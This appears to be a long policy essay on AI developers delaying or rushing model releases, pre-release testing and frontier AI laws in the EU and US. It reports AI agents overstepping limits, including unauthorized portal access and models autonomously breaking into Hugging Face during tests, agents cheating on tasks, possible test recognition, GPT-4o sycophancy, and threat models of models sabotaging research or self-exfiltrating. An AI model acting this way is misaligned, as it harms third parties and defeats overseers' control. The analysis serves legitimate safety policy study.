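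OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. One of its agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, and its models had broken into another company's systems in July. OpenAI would have had difficulty defending the release of a model that had just failed tests of whether it stayed within its authorization.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate over the decision peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

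OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. In early December the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

The extra weeks may not explain this result, which doesn't show what GPT-6.1 would have scored or whether OpenAI would have reached 0.8% without canceling it. Scores can differ greatly for other reasons. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs, almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Cheating on a task is also only loosely related to the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 may have recognized some of the tests. Comparing GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 on the same scenarios, and knowing what OpenAI changed between them, would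 provide much better evidence.

### Anthropic holds back new models

In an essay published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described three delays that some news reports conflated. In one, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

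The other two measures apply to finished or nearly finished models. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches, because its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

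Anthropic's pause on general release is better evidence than the GPT-6.1 case that safety can outweigh sales. Customers rarely ask for stricter misuse filters and often complain about them, as they did with Fable 5. Most of the people the filters protect will never buy anything from Anthropic. But outsiders can't judge how much Anthropic gave up, because Amodei named no models or dates when he described the pause. He also gave no measurable standard that the filters have to meet, so Anthropic could end the pause whenever waiting became too expensive.

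Anthropic also had reputational reasons to act. Earlier in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months.

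Amodei called the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains that Anthropic is continuing its other research, and thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

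Both descriptions can be right. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay is half its lead. But if its researchers spend those weeks finding better training methods, the training run that starts in January may make up most of the lost time. Two to three days is about 5% to 7% of the delay.

The forecast also doesn't measure whether the delay achieves the purpose Amodei gave for it. Six weeks of security work could make the weights much harder to steal even if the next model arrived on almost the same day. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models to areas such as alignment, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

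Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic continued this until AI research was fully automated, that point would come about two weeks later. The group supports the wait but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement.

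Both companies had stopped some work earlier in the year. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the July break-in (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic paused training in some environments after Claude took unauthorized actions (Axios, 2026). Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before the reassignment could end. Criteria like these are more useful than a fixed number of weeks because they tie the end of a delay to its purpose.

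Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the temporary slowdowns a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Anthropic's earliest example of a delayed release predates its partnerships with the big cloud platforms. Amodei has said that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months, at a clear cost to the business. A competitor started the race anyway, and Anthropic released its model afterward. This is Amodei's own account, given years later, but it illustrates why a developer might think that delaying a release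 achieves little if competitors don't do the same.

Some employees doubt that executives will keep choosing to delay releases. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us". In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described "intense competitive pressure" on every company not to slow down alone. The statement attributed this pressure to competition between companies and countries, not to contracts with partners.

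### The GPT-4o update that made testers uneasy

OpenAI made the opposite choice in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update went wrong, and OpenAI published an unusually frank account of it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Among other changes, OpenAI had begun rewarding the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the reward that limited sycophancy. The update's results on the standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

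Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against good test scores and positive user feedback. OpenAI launched the update on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later to limit the harm, and on April 28 it began returning users to the earlier version, a process that took about a day.

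By OpenAI's account, testers noticed something that made them uneasy, and the company overruled them, which it later called "the wrong call". The account doesn't suggest that the testers ran out of time. A longer evaluation would have helped only if someone had used it to measure what was bothering them, for example by checking whether the model agreed with users who were plainly wrong.

OpenAI did not mention a partner or delivery date in its explanation either. The commercial influence came through the users' approval, which OpenAI used to train the model and to decide whether to launch it. Customers can reward a developer for safety, as Anthropic's sales suggest, but in a short trial they can also prefer the more harmful version.

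OpenAI promised afterward to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 seventeen months later is consistent with that promise. But GPT-6.1 had failed tests, so OpenAI didn't face the choice it had in 2025 between good scores and a tester's intuition.

### What the delays cost partners and customers

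Customers lost little that they already had in any of these cases.

| Decision | What the developer held back | What customers could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra canceled, September 2026 | A new model due in October | GPT-6 Astra, less than a month old |
| Anthropic's pause on general release, announced November 2026 | New frontier models | Existing models, including Fable 5.2 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, announced November 2026 | The start of training for a future model | All of Anthropic's existing models |
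| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Nothing until after launch | The earlier GPT-4o, after the rollback |

A product maker that had planned a feature around GPT-6.1 had to wait for GPT-6.2, which arrived about two to six weeks after the original date, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the availability of Anthropic's current models. The pause on general release could hurt customers more if it continues while competitors release better models.

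The articles by Stanciuc and Nolan mention no partner that objected to a delay and no contract that penalized one. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because the sales contracts are mostly secret and a partner would probably complain in private. OpenAI's published terms with Microsoft contain no launch dates, so canceling GPT-6.1 would not have broken them. Nothing suggests that a partner asked for any of the delays.

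Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's essay, according to Nolan. Investors may have thought that a safer company would be worth more, taken the essay as a sign that Anthropic's unreleased models were very powerful, or reacted to something else. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which, but the rise is evidence against the idea that announcing a safety delay always lowers a listed company's share price.

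A developer can also reverse a bad launch more easily when no partner holds a copy of the model. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update quickly because it controlled ChatGPT. If a cloud platform had copied the update's weights to its own servers, the platform would have had to withdraw it too, and a product maker that had fine-tuned the update might have had to redo the fine-tuning on the earlier version. A contract could require partners to keep the previous version ready and to switch back within a set number of hours.

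The known cases probably make developers look more cautious than they are. A canceled launch becomes news if people were expecting the model, and the developer can take credit for its restraint. A rushed launch that causes no obvious harm looks like any other launch. The public knows about OpenAI's compressed 2024 tests of GPT-4o only because people familiar with the work talked to reporters.

In a hypothetical case, developers delay ten launches for safety and rush thirty. If the public learns about eight of the delays and three of the rushed launches, delays will seem more than twice as common as rushed launches, when they were actually a third as common. Some delays also stay hidden. Anthropic's postponed launches became public only when Amodei mentioned them, and a developer that adds two weeks to its schedule before announcing a release date may never disclose the delay. An outside auditor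 could count delays and rushed launches fairly with access to a log of every planned release date, every change to it and the reason.

### Whether release is the right checkpoint

In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios reported that the models acted autonomously. A stricter review on launch day couldn't have prevented this, because the testing caused the harm.

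METR had described the general problem eighteen months earlier, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). METR argued that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company, unlike cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users and so suit testing before release. Someone might steal the model's weights, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody gave it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

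These dangers require checks at different times. Developers need protection against theft before the weights exist, because nobody can recover a stolen copy. METR recommended that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and test it for dangerous capabilities before employees use it widely. It also recommended better monitoring inside companies, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and public rules on how a developer decides to build a larger model.

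After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," because a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, stronger containment and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to securely contain a system much smarter than its builders.

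Hobbhahn is right about models that cause harm by themselves, and the breach is good evidence for his view. But misuse by the public still begins at release. A criminal can't get help with a cyberattack from a model that only the developer's staff can use, unless someone steals or leaks the model. METR made the same concession in 2025, writing that testing before deployment was probably necessary, though not sufficient.

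Some tests also have to come late. Nobody can measure how well the launch configuration resists jailbreaks until its filters and instructions exist.

Developers have begun to add earlier checks while keeping the later ones. OpenAI ran an alignment test that could have blocked GPT-6 Astra's use inside the company, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review conducted before internal deployment. In November, Anthropic delayed the training of one model, restricted its employees' use of another and paused general releases.

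Earlier checks may also be easier to protect from partners' commercial pressure. When a developer is deciding whether to start training a model, no product maker has announced a feature that depends on it, and no cloud platform has prepared to sell it. A few weeks before launch, a delay would disrupt many more people's plans. However, a check before training has to rely on forecasts, which a hurried executive can dispute more easily than a failed test.

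Keeping the most powerful models inside the company would not remove the commercial incentive either. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Companies could still earn money from these models by giving outsiders access to their abilities through products for business, science and mathematics. If a developer's safety framework required the full set of tests only before release, such a model might never have to pass them. To prevent this, the developer could require the same dangerous-capability and alignment tests before a model does any paid work, whether or not customers can send it requests directly.

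## What laws and government agreements require before release

In most of the cases so far, the developer decided how long to test a model and whether to wait. A few laws now limit that choice. The EU requires developers to test their most capable models before selling them there, and several US states require them to publish safety policies. None of these laws sets a minimum testing period. The clearest cases of a government changing a release in 2026 involved the US federal government, although Congress has passed no law on frontier models.

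### Which models developers must test

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks they could pose across the EU.

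The EU AI Act leaves the details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the Code is voluntary. The Act's duties are still binding, so a developer that doesn't sign the Code has to show some other way that it complies.

Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market. They identify the risks, analyze each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and start again. They don't have to repeat earlier work that still applies to the model, so they can assess a small update quickly.

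The assessment should also account for the software that customers will foreseeably build the model into and the computing power they will give it. This could cover some of the differences between the tested model and the finished product. For example, a developer that sells to shops can easily foresee that some will tell the model to push expensive products.

The Code also calls for independent external evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

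California's law on frontier models, *SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using a model inside the company, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, but developers can be fined for breaking their own framework. A developer that has promised to run a test before release therefore has a legal reason to run it, even if a partner is impatient, though the risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less.

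Governments do most of their own testing under agreements with companies. By May 2026 the US government's testing center, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models and many with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements that month with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. The announcement does not specify whether Microsoft's agreement covers only the models Microsoft trains or also those it hosts for others.

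The UK's AISI also depends on voluntary access, because no UK law entitles it to see a model before release. A White House request was therefore enough to keep it from testing three models in September.

### How long testing must last

The closest thing to a legal standard for testing time is the Code's guideline of at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Because the guideline says "most", a developer that allows ten days can argue that its model is one of the exceptions. The short windows that outside testers have had also don't prove that any developer broke the Code, because the developer's own staff may have tested the same model for much longer.

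The Code is firmer about paperwork, requiring signatories to confirm their safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. This should make it harder to write a convenient policy at the last minute, though developers can still update a framework if they record what they changed and why.

The only federal time period in the US is voluntary. President Trump's June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for "up to 30 days". An unsigned draft had allowed up to 90, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer five days and still be within the order.

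The period also runs only until the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be weeks before the public launch. Many news reports implied that it ended later.

Agencies finished the framework by their August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government did not publish the framework, but Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites sources who described some of its contents. According to them, it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. During the review, the developer limits its employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment and logs who uses it.

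Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. This avoids testing a checkpoint that customers never get, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the government finds.

### What developers must publish, and who checks it

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on a new model before or when deploying it, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, but it prohibits them from falsely claiming that they did.

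The report that California's SB 53 requires on launch day rarely delays a launch, because the leading developers already publish system cards. The law mainly prevents developers from dropping the practice when it becomes inconvenient. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer that learns to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside the law. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year.

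New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. None of these requirements includes a minimum testing time.

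An annual audit can establish whether a developer followed its framework over the past year. It will usually come too late to affect a particular launch, but executives who expect an auditor to read the launch records may be less willing to cut a test short.

Six companies have agreed to audits sooner than Illinois requires. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They accepted deadlines at a meeting on December 3. Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards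 follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord legally binding. The deadlines apply to companies, not individual models, so a developer could meet them all and still give testers only three days with its next model. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple did not sign. Of the three cloud platforms that sell Claude, only Google is covered, and it signed as a developer of its own models.

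BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories of the Code must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report covers the risks, the analysis and the safeguards, so the AI Office can check a developer's reasoning in a way that readers of a system card can't. But the EU shares less of the information it gets, and a product maker choosing between two models may never see the report.

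The US framework is even more secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the government would not reveal the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government still hadn't published the framework by mid-October. Even companies that want to cooperate may struggle to tell whether the framework covers their model. One source told Axios in September that the definition of a new frontier model amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making one (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

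### Who can stop a release

The EU has the clearest legal power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began only on August 2, 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

A fine of that size could deter a developer from skipping a required test. Four quarters like Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 would bring in $68 billion, 3% of which is about $2 billion. In the earlier illustration, a two-week delay cost at most $259 million. A developer that thought it had more than about a 13% chance of getting the maximum fine would therefore expect to lose money by skipping the test. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is what one to three hours of delay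 cost in the same example.

The US federal government has relied on requests and export controls. In June 2026, an export control order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only after the public launch. The Commerce Department gave the company about 90 minutes' notice, according to Quartz (2026).

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. Before the launch, it had shown officials its plans and what the models could do, and had shared the partners' names with the government (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Twenty partners got access through Amazon's Bedrock, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

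CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch came 13 days after the preview began, on July 9. The June order had called for a framework, but agencies hadn't finished it, so no formal notice period applied and OpenAI was responding to a request.

Sources disagree on whether it could have refused. In *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system.

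The text of the order partly supports both sides. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it leaves the government's other powers intact, including the export controls it had just used on Anthropic. A company that has watched a rival lose its two best models at 90 minutes' notice will probably feel pressure to comply with even a polite request. But nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, and OpenAI described the step as the best path to a wide release.

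OpenAI also said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks. The 13 days had some value for safety, because OpenAI used the preview to have experts keep attacking the model and to learn whether its filters blocked legitimate work.

Several proposals in Congress would replace the current improvised approach with legal authority. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

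| Proposal | Notable feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Leaves out binding federal safety standards, despite the power to block models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and developers' liability for some harm to third parties; most measures start after 18 months |

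Anthropic circulated a weaker bill. Under the bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Pre-release tests rarely produce such proof. They more often leave doubts that another few weeks of testing might settle, and a court applying this standard would have to let the launch go ahead despite those doubts.

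Schiff's approval requirement would change partners' influence the most. A cloud platform could still press a developer to launch sooner, but the developer couldn't launch until a regulator approved. The platform might lobby the regulator instead. Such a law would probably also face a First Amendment challenge, since the amendment may protect some of what models produce.

### What the rest of the supply chain owes

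Of these jurisdictions, only the EU has frontier rules that address product makers in any detail. A developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can do and where it fails. Under the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), a product maker can ask for more information if it needs it, and the developer normally has to answer within 14 days. A product maker that asks a month before launch can therefore plan its own tests around the answer.

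A company that changes a model can become its legal provider and take over the developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Our tax-software company would fall far below it. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the threshold is 10^26. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion parameters on 100 million tokens of tax returns takes roughly 6 × 10^20 operations, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than 1/100,000 of the threshold.

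Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The computing power a company uses to modify a model is therefore a poor guide to how much safety it has removed. A better trigger for legal requirements might be a change in the model's refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests, although companies would then have an incentive to train on that set.

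Makers of products that the EU counts as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, have other duties. In July 2026, the EU postponed those duties to December 2027 for some products and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor SB 53 requires a cloud platform that only hosts another company's model to test it.

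### One model on its way to market

An invented case shows how the dates fit together. A large US developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer has signed the EU Code and takes part in the voluntary US framework. On March 3, 2027, it will give the model to selected American companies for real work. On March 17, it will release the model everywhere through its own API, a cloud platform and the tax company's assistant, which has customers in California and Germany.

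| Date | Who | What they owe | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Developer | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations | EU AI Act |
| February 1 | Developer | Give the US government access, if it offers the full 30 days | US order (voluntary) |
| February 17 | Developer | Start evaluations, if they are to last 20 business days | EU Code (not a strict minimum) |
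| March 3 | Developer | Publish a transparency report | SB 53 |
| March 3 | Developer | Have a confirmed safety framework | EU Code |
| By March 17 | Developer | Finish the full risk assessment and send the Model Report to the AI Office | EU Code |
| By March 17 | Developer | Give the tax company documentation about the model | EU AI Act |
| March 17 | Tax company | Make sure users know they are dealing with an AI | EU AI Act |
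| March 17 | Cloud platform | Nothing, if it only hosts the model | – |

SB 53 counts a model as deployed when its developer gives it to another company to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. California's report is therefore due two weeks before the public launch. The EU deadlines depend on when the model reaches the EU market, so if one of the early partners were German, those deadlines would probably move up to March 3 as well.

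Suppose the developer's testers find a new jailbreak on March 10, a week before a launch that three companies have been preparing for. Nothing in the table automatically stops the launch. Under the Code, the developer itself must decide whether the risk is still acceptable and, if it isn't, add safeguards and reassess. The AI Office could object, but it might not receive the Model Report until just before the launch.

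No rule in the table requires anyone to test the tax assistant itself. The developer tests the model, giving some thought to how customers might use it, and the tax company must disclose that its assistant is an AI. If the company writes reckless instructions or switches off a filter, its customers may use the assistant before anyone has thoroughly tested the result.

The developer also faces deadlines after launch. If it learns on March 20 of an incident serious enough to report everywhere, its report is due in New York by March 23 and in California by April 4. The EU Code allows only two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The tax company may well notice the problem first, so its contract should require it to alert the developer within hours.

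### How a weak rule can make products less safe

If nobody has to test the tax assistant, regulators could set a safety standard for product makers, but this can make the assistant less safe, according to a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025).

The model has a regulator, a developer and a product maker. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how much safety to build into the AI model, and the product maker chooses how much to add. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

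In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes. If they split the revenue equally, the payoffs are:

developer's payoff = ½ × (final safety) − (safety the developer builds in)²

product maker's payoff = ½ × (final safety) − (safety the product maker adds)²

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.50.

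Now suppose the regulator requires the product maker to reach a safety level of at least 0.40, which is lower than the product's current level. Because the product maker must meet this minimum, the developer can contribute nothing and leave it to add all 0.40 itself. The product maker earns much less than before, but still slightly more than it would by walking away. The product becomes less safe, and the developer is better off because it gets half the revenue at no cost.

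| Minimum safety level | Developer builds in | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Product maker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the product maker only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the product maker only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the product maker | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the product maker reduces safety. The developer wouldn't exploit a lower minimum, because it would lose too much revenue. A minimum above 0.50 raises safety, but at 0.60 the product maker does nearly all the work for no profit. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this version of the model, some weak minimum reduces safety under any revenue split that gives each company a share. They also found this effect in simulations of a version where companies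 also invest in performance.

The last row of the table shows that both companies earn more under strict rules than under none. They can't achieve this on their own, because once the developer has invested, the product maker gains by adding less than it promised. A law that binds both makes the promise credible. This might help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation, though companies can also have less admirable reasons, such as hindering smaller rivals.

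The model depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the regulator can measure safety as a single number and punish every violation. It also assumes that there is only one developer, so the product maker can't switch to a safer supplier and the developer isn't racing anyone. Finally, it assumes that the product maker can add safety but not remove it, whereas Petrova and Burden's experiments showed that a few lines of sales instructions can remove a great deal.

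The most important assumption is that safer products earn more. This is plausible for reliability, but much less so for safeguards against help with biological weapons, because few customers would notice them. If safety brought in no revenue in the simple version, neither company would invest in it without regulation, so a weak rule could not reduce their investment. The argument that weak rules backfire is therefore stronger for everyday product safety than for the catastrophic risks that frontier laws mostly address.

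A weak safety rule aimed only at finished products, such as toys or medical chatbots, might backfire by leading developers to leave more of the safety work to companies that know less about the model. The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't fit this pattern because they put their main duties on developers. Legislators should be more careful with rules that cover only finished products.

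### Whether the law should set a minimum window

A law could make the Code's 20 business days a strict minimum for testing. This would protect testing time from pressure by partners and rivals, but it would have several drawbacks.

A mandatory testing period could delay improvements to safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o update began flattering users, the company began restoring the earlier version within three days. A rule that required 20 business days of testing for every change would have left people with the worse model for a month. Legislators can largely avoid this by exempting rollbacks and urgent fixes, and by letting developers reuse earlier results, as the Code does. The exemption needs limits, because a developer could label a new model a fix to avoid testing it.

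Any fixed testing period will also be wrong for many models. Twenty days is too long for a minor update to a weak model and may be too short for a model close to a dangerous threshold. Developers might do only the minimum, or begin the period with an early checkpoint and keep changing the model. A law could instead base the length on how much more capable the new model is than the last one tested, and require part of the period to be repeated after a substantial change. That rule would be fairer, but easier to dispute and harder to enforce than a fixed number of days.

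There may not be enough qualified evaluators. At 20 business days per model, Anthropic's releases alone would have kept an evaluator busy for most of the summer of 2026. Some launches would therefore be delayed for reasons unrelated to risk. The Code avoids this delay by making an exception for developers that can't find an evaluator, but the exception removes the protection of evaluation when evaluators are scarce. Illinois's approach seems better because it announced in 2026 that audits will start in 2028, which gives firms time to hire and train people for work they know will exist.

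OpenAI's objection that defenders lose access to better tools also applies to a minimum testing window. A flaw in hospital software goes unfixed for longer if the model that could find it is still in testing. The law could let vetted defenders use the model during the window, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners did, once the tests for dangerous capabilities are complete. But some customers would then have the model before testing had finished, and their number would probably grow.

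The objection about foreign competitors is harder to answer, because a US law can't make a Chinese developer wait and the current US framework leaves out open models. The EU can at least apply its rules to everyone who sells there, wherever they train their models. But a developer can still launch elsewhere first, as Apple did when it released its new Siri outside the EU.

Among companies that sell in the same market, though, a minimum window would reduce the pressure to keep testing short. A developer that waits alone may lose customers to a rival, but if all of them have to wait, a cloud platform that wants a new model sooner can't get one from a competitor. The companies would still give up some revenue, and the public would get each new model at most about four weeks later. That seems a small sacrifice for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but it probably isn't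 worth it for a modest update to a coding assistant.
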